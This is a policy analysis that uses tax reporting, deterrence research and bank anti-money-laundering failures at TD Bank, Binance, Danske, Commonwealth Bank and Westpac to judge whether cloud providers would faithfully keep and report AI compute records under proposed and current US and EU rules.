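Tax collection provides the best evidence that reporting by private firms can work. American employers, banks and brokers send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) forms called information returns, which state how much they paid each person. The IRS can compare these amounts with the person's tax return. In *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), the IRS used audits to estimate how much income people misreport when it receives such forms and when it doesn't.

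| What the payer does | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| Reports most of it | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
| Reports some of it | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Reports little or none of it | Sole proprietors' profits, rent | 55% |

The people in these groups differ, and someone who wants to evade tax might choose to be self-employed. But *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011), which describes a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, suggests that the reporting itself matters a great deal. The tax authority audited half of the taxpayers, chosen at random. Evasion was close to zero for income that somebody else had reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Many taxpayers had both kinds of income, so the difference can't come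 only from honest people having different jobs.

These studies measure whether taxpayers are honest, so they are only indirect evidence that most employers and banks file their forms. The IRS could hardly find a 1% misreporting rate for wages if employers often failed to report them.

Employers have more reason to report wages than banks have to report suspicious activity. An employer can deduct wages from its taxable profit, so hiding them costs it money. The worker also receives a copy of the wage form and may complain if it is wrong. A bank gains nothing by filing a suspicious activity report and must keep it secret from the customer, so nobody outside the bank can notice when one is missing.

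Reporting is also less effective when it covers only part of what the state needs to know. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their declared revenue did not match other records. Firms that amended their returns declared more revenue, but for each extra dollar of revenue they claimed 96 cents more in costs, which the authority could not check as easily.

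### When heavy fines produce too many reports

The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if a state tries to get banks to report more by raising the fine for missing a launderer, the authorities can end up knowing less than before.

In his model, a bank watches every transaction but can only judge some more likely than others to be criminal. The government pays for investigations and relies on the bank's reports to choose its targets. It can fine the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but does not fine it for reporting an innocent one. It also cannot verify how suspicious the bank found a transaction.

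The bank will report a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it is larger than the cost of a report. That means *p* × *F* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a fine for not reporting, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of a report. If a report costs $1,000 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction where *p* is above 10%. If the fine rises to $67,544, the lowest maximum fine that applied to each of Binance's missing reports, the threshold falls to about 1.5%.

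Higher fines can lead banks to file so many reports that the police catch fewer launderers. In a hypothetical example, a bank facing the lower fine files 100 reports, 30 of them about real launderers. The police have time to investigate 100 reports, so they catch all 30. Facing the higher fine, the bank files 1,000 reports, 50 of them about launderers. The police can still investigate only 100 and can't tell the strong reports from the weak ones, so they catch five on average. If a bank reported every transaction, its reports would help the police no more than if it reported none.

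Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they file only when they have good reason. He finds American data consistent with his model. The fee would be risky at a bank like TD, which already kept its monitoring rules narrow to avoid the cost of reviewing alerts.

The model relies on police who take reports one at a time, whereas American investigators mostly search a database. They searched FinCEN's records more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. A weak report does little harm when an investigator is looking up a particular name, and it may even help. Too many weak reports are a bigger problem for analysts looking for new suspects, because they have to decide which reports to read.

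It is hard to judge from FinCEN's figures how useful the reports are today. In the same year, the main subject appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened, but more than 20 million cash reports arrive each year, so many people of interest would appear in one anyway. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, usually a suspicious activity report, which was 11.7%. About 39% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime had a link to suspicious activity or cash reports. In a FinCEN survey of people who use its database, 91% found the information valuable, but FinCEN warned that low response rates might limit the usefulness of the results.

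Banks probably file too many weak reports, but not so many that the rest have become useless. They still filter heavily before they file. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018 and filed nine reports.

The problem is much smaller for threshold reports. They don't depend on suspicion, so a bank cannot lower its standard for it, and each report costs little, about $7 on average at the 11 banks GAO studied. Threshold reports can still be too numerous. FinCEN calculated that doubling the cash limit to $20,000 would have cut banks' cash reports by about 65% in 2018, while doubling the limit for suspicious transactions would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21%. Law enforcement agencies opposed both changes because they would lose information.

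### When breaking the rule pays

A firm that cares only about money will break a reporting rule if it expects to save more than it expects to pay. In the simplest version, which follows the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, breaking the rule pays when

yearly saving × number of years > chance of detection × penalty.

TD Bank paid about $3.09 billion for failures that lasted roughly ten years. If detection had been certain, the bank would have profited only by saving more than $309 million a year. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty would have been about $773 million, and the break-even saving about $77 million a year.

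Getting caught cost TD more than the penalty, because the bank also expected to spend a total of $911 million to $961 million on repairs in 2026 and 2027. Adding the midpoint of that range to the penalty raises the break-even point by almost a third.

| Costs counted | Break-even saving if detection is certain | Break-even saving at one chance in four |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | $309 million a year | $77 million a year |
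| Penalty and two years of repairs | $403 million a year | $101 million a year |

The second row is somewhat too high because the bank would have had to spend part of the repair money on a proper program anyway. But it leaves out repairs before 2026 and the cap on TD's assets. If the cap prevents TD from adding $10 billion in assets that would have earned 1% a year, it costs the bank another $100 million a year.

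The delay before payment has the opposite effect, because the bank saved money from the start and paid the penalty only at the end. If it could earn 5% a year on those savings in the meantime, the break-even saving for the penalty alone would drop from $309 million to about $246 million.

Nobody outside the bank knows how much TD saved. None of the 11 banks in GAO's study spent more than about $21 million directly on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. A bank that avoided spending $21 million a year for ten years would save $210 million, and the expected cost of a $3.09 billion penalty would exceed that saving if the chance of detection were above 7%. TD would have needed a bigger program than most of those banks, and the cost of fixing its program suggests a much bigger one. But the comparison makes it plausible that a penalty of this size exceeds what most banks could save.

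Managers have to guess the penalty in advance. In 2013 TD had just paid $37.5 million for its earlier failures. If its managers expected the next penalty to be similar, the break-even saving over ten years was under $4 million a year, even if detection was certain. The $3.09 billion penalty came as a surprise, so it could not have deterred TD, but it may deter other banks now that they have seen it.

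The formula also assumes that one person makes a bank's decisions and stays for ten years. A manager who keeps the budget flat may get a good review this year and leave before investigators arrive, as most of the executives involved at Danske did. The formula explains little about mistakes such as Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code, which brought the bank no significant savings. Penalties can reduce mistakes only indirectly, by giving firms a reason to pay for checks that find them.

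### Studies of deterrence and repeat offending

Researchers have difficulty studying whether fines make banks report more, because they cannot observe how many reports a bank should have filed. The best studies of penalties come from pollution and workplace safety, where inspectors can count violations.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines large American pulp and paper mills, which measure their own discharges and report them to the government. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Some mills might have responded by falsifying their reports, but the result is still encouraging for self-reporting systems.

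Publicity can also deter violations. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines passed a cutoff. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared facilities near employers just above the cutoff with facilities near those just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby facilities in the same industry. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction.

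Both studies suggest that firms watch what happens to similar firms. But the studies concern hazards that inspectors can find fairly reliably, so an employer that ignored the warning ran a real risk of getting caught. A gap in a bank's monitoring software is much less likely to be discovered, and a fine should have less effect when firms don't expect anyone to find the next violation. The message-retention sweep fits this reading, since texting on a personal phone is very hard for others to see.

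Who the auditor works for also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. The result is still a good reason to worry about compliance tests like the one Binance arranged for itself.

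Evidence on repeat offending is thinner. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is a share of settlements, so it is not the rate at which companies reoffend, though people sometimes quote it that way. Many of these companies also have hundreds of thousands of employees and are already known to prosecutors, so some would settle again even if the first penalty had improved their behavior.

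TD Bank and UBS Financial Services are clearer examples of firms whose first penalty did not work. TD's second penalty was about 80 times its first, and UBS's was almost nine times its first. Both first fines were small enough for a large firm to absorb without changing much. These cases are therefore weak evidence about the effect of very large penalties, and it will take years to find out whether TD's second penalty works better.

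### Fewer monitors and softer enforcement since 2025

The chance of detection and the likely penalty both depend on government policy, which has become more lenient in several respects since January 2025. *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Justice Department paused its corporate monitorships in 2025 for an informal review. In March 2025 a judge granted the department's request to end the monitorship of Glencore, a mining company involved in foreign bribery. Later that year the department dropped its requirement that Boeing have an independent monitor.

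In May 2025 the Justice Department issued new guidance telling prosecutors to impose a monitor only when the benefits outweighed the costs, and to cap the monitor's fees. Critics have long complained that monitors are expensive and sometimes achieve little. Capping fees is a reasonable answer to the first complaint, but ending monitorships early is harder to defend, because a firm that failed for a decade has usually promised improvements before. In April 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal had to write to the Justice Department and FinCEN to ask what had become of Binance's monitors, which suggests that the public can learn little about whether a monitor is working.

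Cryptocurrency firms have benefited most from the easing of enforcement. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors not to charge regulatory violations such as breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act in cryptocurrency cases unless the defendant knew of the licensing or registration requirement and willfully violated it. From February 2025 the SEC also dropped seven cases against cryptocurrency firms and their founders, including a separate one against Binance. In October 2025 President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, which removed one of the few personal consequences in any of these cases.

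The SEC now emphasizes charging individuals more than it used to. About two thirds of its new cases in fiscal year 2025 named at least one person, as did nearly nine in ten of those it filed under its new leadership. This could in principle fix the problem of managers who leave before their firm is penalized. But the agency has concentrated on fraud and is not charging managers who let records disappear.

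FinCEN's list of penalties for fiscal year 2025 ends on January 31, eleven days after the change of administration and eight months before the fiscal year closed. Large investigations take years, so an eight-month gap is weak evidence that enforcement has declined, and FinCEN fined UBS heavily in August 2026. FinCEN's stated priorities have changed more clearly. In its annual report, FinCEN credits deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), and its proposed rule would give examiners less room to criticize a bank's program.

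If a bank believes that its chance of facing a penalty like TD's has fallen from one in four to one in eight, its break-even saving falls by half, to about $39 million a year. That belief may not be sensible, because TD's failures ran through parts of three presidencies, and a bank that cuts its compliance budget in 2026 cannot know who will be investigating it in 2036.

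## What the cases have in common and where they differ

TD Bank, Binance, Danske Bank, Commonwealth Bank and Westpac all failed for years to report what the law required, though all had the money to do better. They differ in who knew about the failure and how it ended.

| Firm | Main duty that failed | Years | Who inside knew | Who discovered it | Penalty | Conduct since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
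| TD Bank | Monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones | At least 2012–2024 | Compliance managers, from 2012 | A regulator, after staff had known for years | $3.09 billion | Repairs still unfinished more than a year after it settled |
| Binance | Registering, identifying customers and reporting suspicious transactions | 2017–2023 | The chief executive and senior managers | FinCEN, through its own investigation | $4.32 billion | Under review for compliance with its settlement |
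| Danske Bank | Identifying customers and monitoring payments in Estonia | 2007–2016 | Branch staff; headquarters by early 2014 | The Estonian supervisor in 2007, an employee in 2013 | $2.06 billion | Closed the branch in 2019, finished probation in 2025 |
| Commonwealth Bank | Sending threshold reports on cash deposits | 2012–2015 | Apparently nobody | AUSTRAC | A$700 million | Checks deposits against reports every week |
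| Westpac | Reporting international transfers | 2013–2018 | A few employees, in part, from 2017 | Westpac | A$1.3 billion | Compares payments with reports; caught a new fault in 2019 |

The Westpac dates come from the court case, and the bank had probably left out the same reports since 2011. The penalties also cover other failures, such as Commonwealth Bank's poor monitoring of customers.

Failures did not end sooner when people inside the firm knew about them. Managers at TD Bank, Binance and Danske's branch knew of serious problems, yet those failures lasted six to twelve years. Nobody at Commonwealth Bank seems to have known about the missing reports, but that failure lasted less than three years because the bank fixed the fault within weeks of AUSTRAC asking about it. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether the person who finds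 a failure is able and willing to end it.

### Refusal, neglect and error

Binance refused to report. Its managers had good reason to know that the law applied to exchanges like theirs. Thirteen days after Binance opened, FinCEN penalized BTC-e, another exchange that let customers trade without identifying themselves. A contractor later briefed Binance's chief compliance officer on the parallels, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order* (2023). In 2019 a contractor linked certain Binance accounts to ransomware, and the same officer told his staff to do nothing because the accounts belonged to a valuable client. Better software would not have changed that decision. A government dealing with refusal needs penalties for the people who decide and evidence that the firm does not control, such as the public blockchain.

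TD Bank accepted its duties but would not pay to perform them. Danske's headquarters behaved similarly when it abandoned the Estonian branch's move to the group's computer system and then did not make the extra effort it had promised. The remedy for such neglect is to make it cost more than compliance, as the cap on TD's assets may do, and to protect the compliance budget from managers who want to keep every budget flat.

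Commonwealth Bank and Westpac believed they were filing their reports. A larger fine can't directly deter a mistake that nobody has noticed. Routinely comparing transactions with reports would have helped, and both banks now do this.

Most of the firms fit more than one of these descriptions. Danske's headquarters neglected the branch, but some of the branch's staff acted more like Binance's managers. The Danish FSA writes that employees there "actively carried out and covered up the violations", and Estonian police arrested ten former employees in December 2018. Because the branch was sending false descriptions, more spending in Copenhagen would have helped only if headquarters had used it to examine the branch's data directly. Binance also saved money by putting off spending on compliance tools and staff, which FinCEN counted against it.

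TD Bank also had undetected errors. At one point it discovered that nearly half of its batches of cash reports had not reached FinCEN. Managers blamed some late reports on the bank's inability to "track all cash transactions to reconcile what should have been filed", a check the Australian banks also lacked.

An error becomes neglect when someone learns of it and does not fix it. In 2019 TD Bank found that its software for cash reports did not check whether staff had entered an identifier, such as a social security number, for the person making the transaction. FinCEN found that the bank gave the fault a low priority and had still not fixed it in 2021. Westpac made a smaller mistake of this kind in 2017, when nobody passed an early warning on to senior managers.

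### How the failures came to light

Police inquiries exposed individual customers but rarely the monitoring faults that had hidden them. A supposed heating and air-conditioning company told TD Bank it would sell at most $500,000 a year. In nine months it moved more than $3.5 million and bought hundreds of plane tickets and visa services, a pattern that FinCEN associates with human trafficking. The bank reported the company only after the police asked about it. A bank responds to an inquiry like this by examining one customer, and the police have no reason to suspect that a whole class of payments is going unmonitored.

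Other firms often noticed suspicious customers earlier. Another bank closed the accounts of the supposed precious metals companies in less than a month. At about the same time, the companies started using TD Bank, which served them for roughly a year. In late 2023 a contractor warned TD about cash withdrawals abroad from some 20,000 accounts, including withdrawals made with several cards at the same machine seconds apart. American banks had similar doubts about Danske's branch, as did contractors about Binance.

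These firms could see the payments directly. But a bank that distrusts a customer usually protects itself by ending the relationship, and the customer then looks for another bank. The precious metals companies went to TD Bank, and Danske's branch went to another American bank. Reports are useful because the authorities can use them to connect what several banks know separately.

Employees usually knew about the problems first. Staff at TD Bank proposed monitoring domestic transfers in 2012, about eleven years before the bank's executives measured the gap in monitoring. Howard Wilkinson described Danske's problems clearly in 2013, but the bank kept his allegations from the Danish FSA for almost four years. The FSA later proposed better protection for whistleblowers and a duty to disclose. This seems right, because an internal warning relies on managers it may embarrass to act on it.

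Westpac was the only one of the five to find its main failure and promptly tell the authorities once senior managers knew. But the lawsuit against Commonwealth Bank probably prompted the review that uncovered the failure.

### Why routine examination came late

Famous cases make examination look worse than it is, because when examiners find a gap in its first year, the bank fixes it and few people hear about it. The cases are still useful for understanding how a large failure can get past examiners.

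Binance avoided routine examination by never registering. At the banks, a common problem was that supervisors relied on descriptions of controls. In 2012 the Danish FSA provisionally concluded that the branch's controls were satisfactory after reviewing the procedures Danske had described to it, which included an automatic monitoring system that did not exist.

In 2013 the Russian central bank sent another warning, this time with a list of suspicious Russian customers. The Estonian supervisor asked Danske's Estonian branch for its documentation on them and found no significant breaches. In 2014 the supervisor inspected the branch twice and found serious weaknesses. Nothing suggests that the controls had worsened in the meantime, so the most likely explanation is that inspectors learned more at the branch than they could from the documents it had sent.

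Visible repairs also reassured supervisors. After the Estonian supervisor's order in 2007, the branch reported that it had closed 597 non-resident accounts. The Non-Resident Portfolio still had about 3,500 customers at the end of that year, according to Bruun & Hjejle. When the supervisor returned in 2009, it found that the branch had followed up on the order appropriately.

The division of responsibility between two countries caused further delay. The Danish FSA considered an inspection in 2013 and repeatedly offered to let the Estonian supervisor take part. The Estonians carried out their two inspections in 2014 without the Danes. It is unclear whether a joint inspection would have happened sooner or found more, but it would have given people who could question headquarters access to the branch's files.

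Examiners found problems at TD Bank, and the bank was slow to fix them. When the OCC (2024) settled with the bank, it found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in the bank's transaction monitoring. That finding is awkward for the OCC, which had examined the bank throughout. Supervisors therefore need better tests and must be ready to penalize firms when the same finding recurs.

### Which records survived

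Some of these firms lost or never collected important information, but all five kept enough transaction records for somebody to reconstruct much of what happened. This may be because firms look after the records they need for their own business and neglect those they keep only for the state.

| Record | Did the firm need it for its own business? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| TD Bank's payments | Yes | Survived |
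| Identification details in TD Bank's cash reports | No | Missing or wrong in more than 1,000 reports |
| Binance's trades | Yes | Survived |
| Identities of Binance's customers | Mostly not | Binance did not collect many of them for years |
| Danske's payments in Estonia | Yes | Survived |
| Real owners of Danske's Estonian customers | Mostly not | Often missing |
| Commonwealth Bank's cash deposits | Yes | Survived |
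| Westpac's payments | Yes | Survived |
| Foreign banks' reference numbers at Westpac | Not after the payment | Lost for 3.5 million payments |
| Employees' text messages at securities firms | Only briefly | Often not archived |
| Microsoft's security logs | Yes | Partly lost |

Most of the cases fit, and Danske's is especially good evidence. Estonian law required banks to keep their records for at least five years, but the branch still had ten years of payment records, so legal duty alone cannot explain why the older half survived. The branch also had no list of the portfolio's customers from before 2013, when it set up a separate department to serve them. Staff later had to reconstruct the earlier lists from the customers' relationship managers.

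Business use seems to protect some of the information in a record, but not always all of it. In July 2023 TD Bank discovered that some international wires carried the wrong country code. That June, about 7% of outgoing international wires had "US" in the destination country field, and staff thought the fault might be ten years old. The money presumably still reached the right accounts, or customers would have complained. But the monitoring software used the country code to look for payments to high-risk countries, so it missed some of them. Westpac's lost reference numbers fit the same pattern.

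Microsoft's missing logs are the clearest counterexample, since Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep them. The loss went unnoticed for days because the services kept working. A bank that lost a customer's deposit would hear from the customer much sooner. Firms may therefore keep a record more reliably when someone would quickly notice it was missing and have a reason to complain. This would also explain why threshold reports can disappear for years, since the customer never expects to see one.

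Firms usually file the reports they make only for the state, too. Even Commonwealth Bank filed the great majority of its threshold reports. Software can produce such records reliably for years, but a failure inconveniences nobody outside the compliance department.

Binance shows that a firm can also alter or delete records it uses in its business when they are evidence against it. Its staff relabeled American users in an internal database. A senior manager explained how they would replace the documents of the 22 largest American customers and added, "There is no work order record." Zhao, the chief executive, told an employee to delete a message about US data from a group chat. These efforts largely failed, since FinCEN obtained enough of the messages to describe them. But they suggest that business use protects records from carelessness much better than from deliberate concealment.

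A selection effect also favors the hypothesis. Investigators can build a large case only if enough records survive, so a firm that had lost its transaction records might never appear in a list like this one. The cases support a modest version of the hypothesis, which is that firms that fail badly at reporting often still have good transaction data, and what they lack is usually information they could do business without.

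### Keeping data until asked and reporting it unasked

A firm that must keep data until the government asks for it can use records it already has a reason to maintain. Keeping the data also gives the firm a second chance to provide it if its reporting fails, as happened at Commonwealth Bank.

The weakness of such a duty is that somebody has to ask for the information. Danske finished closing its Non-Resident Portfolio in January 2016 but did not decide to examine the old transactions until autumn 2017, after journalists had written about the branch. Throughout that time, the bank's systems held the data that showed thousands of suspicious customers. The Estonian police could have requested information on any of these customers, but they first needed a reason to be interested in them.

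The firm must then hand the data over honestly. FinCEN described TD Bank's responses as timely and well organized, though the bank was slow to disclose that some problems were continuing. Binance's responses were often late or incomplete, and it refused to answer fully when asked whether it still had American customers. A duty to keep data therefore works less well with a firm that has something to hide than with one that has been careless.

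When a firm reports without being asked, the government gets a copy that the firm's managers can't later change or withhold. The report can also alert investigators to people they have never heard of. But the government can't tell that a report is missing unless it has another source to compare with the reports it received, as AUSTRAC had in Commonwealth Bank's case.

A lookback can turn some kept data into reports, but it is slow. TD Bank's review starts with transactions from 2018, although its failures date from at least 2012, and FinCEN may extend the review further back. The consultant's results are due by April 2027, when the oldest of these transactions will be about nine years old. Reports that late may still help convict someone or trace assets, but they cannot stop a payment or warn a victim.

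Binance also agreed to a lookback, which the IRS describes as a way to fill the gap in Binance's reporting. The gap will remain wherever Binance never learned who a customer was. A state that plans to rely on a firm's records therefore has to identify in advance the details the firm would not collect for its own purposes, and check from the start that the firm is collecting them.

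## Whether cloud providers would keep and report compute data faithfully

Cloud providers already measure most of what a compute record would contain, because they charge for it. They usually count in chip-hours (one AI chip rented for one hour). A customer that rents 10,000 chips for 30 days buys 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

AI rules often set their thresholds in arithmetic operations, and a regulator can convert chip-hours into operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second when it runs at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, 7.2 million chip-hours come to about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU law presumes that an AI model poses a "systemic risk".

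A regulator would also want several facts that a provider can do business without.

| Fact | Does the provider need it for billing? | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and type of chip | Yes | The customer may pay for chips it leaves idle |
| Dates | Yes | Few |
| Size of the cluster (the connected chips one customer uses) | Yes | A customer may spread one job over several clusters |
| Location of the chips | Usually | The provider may move work between sites |
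| Name of the paying customer | Yes | It may be a shell company or a reseller |
| Customer's real owners | No | The provider may never ask |
| Final user behind a reseller | No | The reseller may not know, or may not tell |
| Purpose of the work | No | The provider usually can't see it |

If cloud providers, like banks, carefully maintain the records they use in their own business, the data in the first five rows should be fairly reliable, and most of the problems should be in the last three.

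Even billing data doesn't always show how much compute was used. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). A customer with reserved chips normally pays for them whether it uses them or not, so the bill shows only how much it could have used. Some data centers only rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, so they have no reason to count chip-hours. When a company trains AI models on its own chips, there is no bill.

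A customer's purpose is the hardest fact for a cloud provider to establish. Providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy, though Tan writes that they are technically able to. Some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to stop the provider from seeing a customer's data. A provider can still infer some things from the outside, because training a large model tends to use a different arrangement of chips from running a finished one, but it cannot tell what data the customer is training on.

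### Three proposals from 2023 and 2024

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses banking rules as its model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed its own rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), published later that year, gives providers a broader role than the 2023 paper does.

| Proposal | What providers would keep | What they would report | What would happen to violators |
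|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Identity, owners and stated purpose of very large customers, and decisions to serve or refuse them | Customers that fit a "high-risk" profile | Penalties for providers, and orders to stop serving a customer |
| Heim and colleagues | Each customer's compute use, in summary form | Whatever the law requires, for domestic as well as foreign customers | Providers would cut off customers that break the rules |
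| Commerce Department | Identities of foreign customers | Large AI training by foreign customers | The Secretary of Commerce could ban or restrict customers from certain countries |

Egan and Heim wanted the checks to begin at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost roughly $50 million. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without having proved its identity.

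Under this scheme, providers would report to the government only the minority of large customers that looked risky, for example because of unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern. These reports would resemble suspicious activity reports, which banks have found the hardest kind to get right. Providers would keep the chip-hour records of all other customers until somebody asked for them.

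Heim and colleagues treat reporting as separate from record-keeping. They also want providers to verify some of what customers claim about their work and to refuse service to customers who break the rules, which in Kraakman's terms makes the provider a bouncer as well as a whistleblower. They argue that a provider could estimate a job's type and size from information it mostly already has, without reading the customer's code or data.

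The Commerce proposal was narrower in that it covered only foreign customers, so an American company training the world's most powerful model would not have appeared in any report. It was broader in that its identity checks applied to foreign customers whatever they used the computing for. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes a written customer identification program that each American provider would have had to maintain. The duties also extended to foreign resellers of American services, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Including resellers was sensible, given how much Binance's brokers hid.

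### The law in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a general rule requiring cloud providers to keep and report compute records. The US Commerce Department took comments on a proposed rule for cloud providers until April 29, 2024, but seems never to have finished it. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the rule was meant to carry out two presidential orders, one on foreign hackers from January 2021 and one on AI from 2023. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed much of the reason for the rule's reporting requirements.

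American law now deals with the subject through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

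A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

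The rule counts capacity at linked data centers together, much as a bank must add up a customer's cash deposits. Data centers that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system that BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025.

The November rule requires licenses, and its main requirement for data centers is "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It will probably produce compute records anyway, because a data center can't show that it is under the limit unless it knows how much capacity each customer has and where that customer's parent company is based. The government will see those records only if it asks for them or the data center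 offers them in support of a license.

In this area of law, to "know" something includes being aware that it is highly probable. In July 2025, BIS imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter in the first such settlement based on this definition, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Guidance from May 2025 also lists warning signs, such as a cloud company that can't affirm that its users are not based in China. A seller that avoids asking questions therefore takes a risk, as does a bank that avoids questioning a customer it has reason to suspect.

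The rule seems to leave data centers inside the United States largely alone, because renting from them involves no export of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would change that by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access directly. It has passed the House of Representatives but still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A second bill, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to, according to the news agency IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Enticement reports rose sharply once Congress made them compulsory, which suggests that a voluntary scheme would miss a lot of misuse.

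The EU's AI Act puts the reporting duty on AI developers. A company whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and developers must document the computing they used. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A cloud provider that only rents out the chips has no such duty, so the Commission depends mostly on what developers tell it.

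### Reasons to expect the banks' failures again

Binance worked hard to protect a few customers who brought in much of its revenue, and large AI developers matter even more to cloud providers. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). A provider expecting even a small share of that money has a strong reason to keep such a customer happy.

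How much this matters depends on what the provider is required to do. A routine report of chip-hours gives a customer little to object to, especially if every other provider files the same report. A provider would face pressure when it had to question a customer's stated purpose, label the customer high-risk or cut the customer off. Binance's compliance officer faced that kind of decision about Customer A in 2020 and approved an exemption the same day.

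Some providers have also invested in their customers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI. A delay to one of these developers would reduce both the provider's cloud sales and the value of its investment. Google and Meta train models on their own hardware, so they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its computing as internal. They are right, but a provider's records of its own use are likely to be less reliable, because no outside customer will dispute them.

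Resellers and foreign subsidiaries would cause problems that other firms have already had. Tan writes that the Chinese company Tencent rented 15,000 advanced chips through a Japanese firm in December 2025, under a contract worth $1.2 billion. A record that named only the Japanese firm as the buyer would be accurate but would omit the actual user. Binance had the same problem with its brokers, and Microsoft with its software resellers. Morgan Lewis warns that some Chinese customers may be unable to agree to contracts that acknowledge American export law, so a provider's foreign staff may have to choose between losing a customer and accepting weaker assurances. This can go badly when headquarters can't read the files, as it did at Danske's branch in Estonia.

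Whatever the provider does, customers can also try to stay out of its records by splitting up their work, hiding behind other companies or moving to countries with weaker rules. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to spot a customer buying from several of them, but American competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim also hoped that a new federal register of company owners would make shell companies easier to identify. FinCEN has since permanently exempted American companies from reporting to the register, so a provider would have less information to check a customer's answers against.

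A new regulator would probably know less than the firms it supervised. Tan cites Government Accountability Office assessments that BIS is already overstretched by controls on physical chips, and expects providers to do most of the vetting themselves.

### Reasons to expect better results

Money launderers have to conceal what they are doing, so banks face customers who actively try to keep their records from being accurate. Most large cloud customers would have no such motive unless a report led to a ban or expensive obligations, since training a large AI model is usually legal and developers often boast about the size of their clusters. Companies barred by export controls from buying the chips are an important exception.

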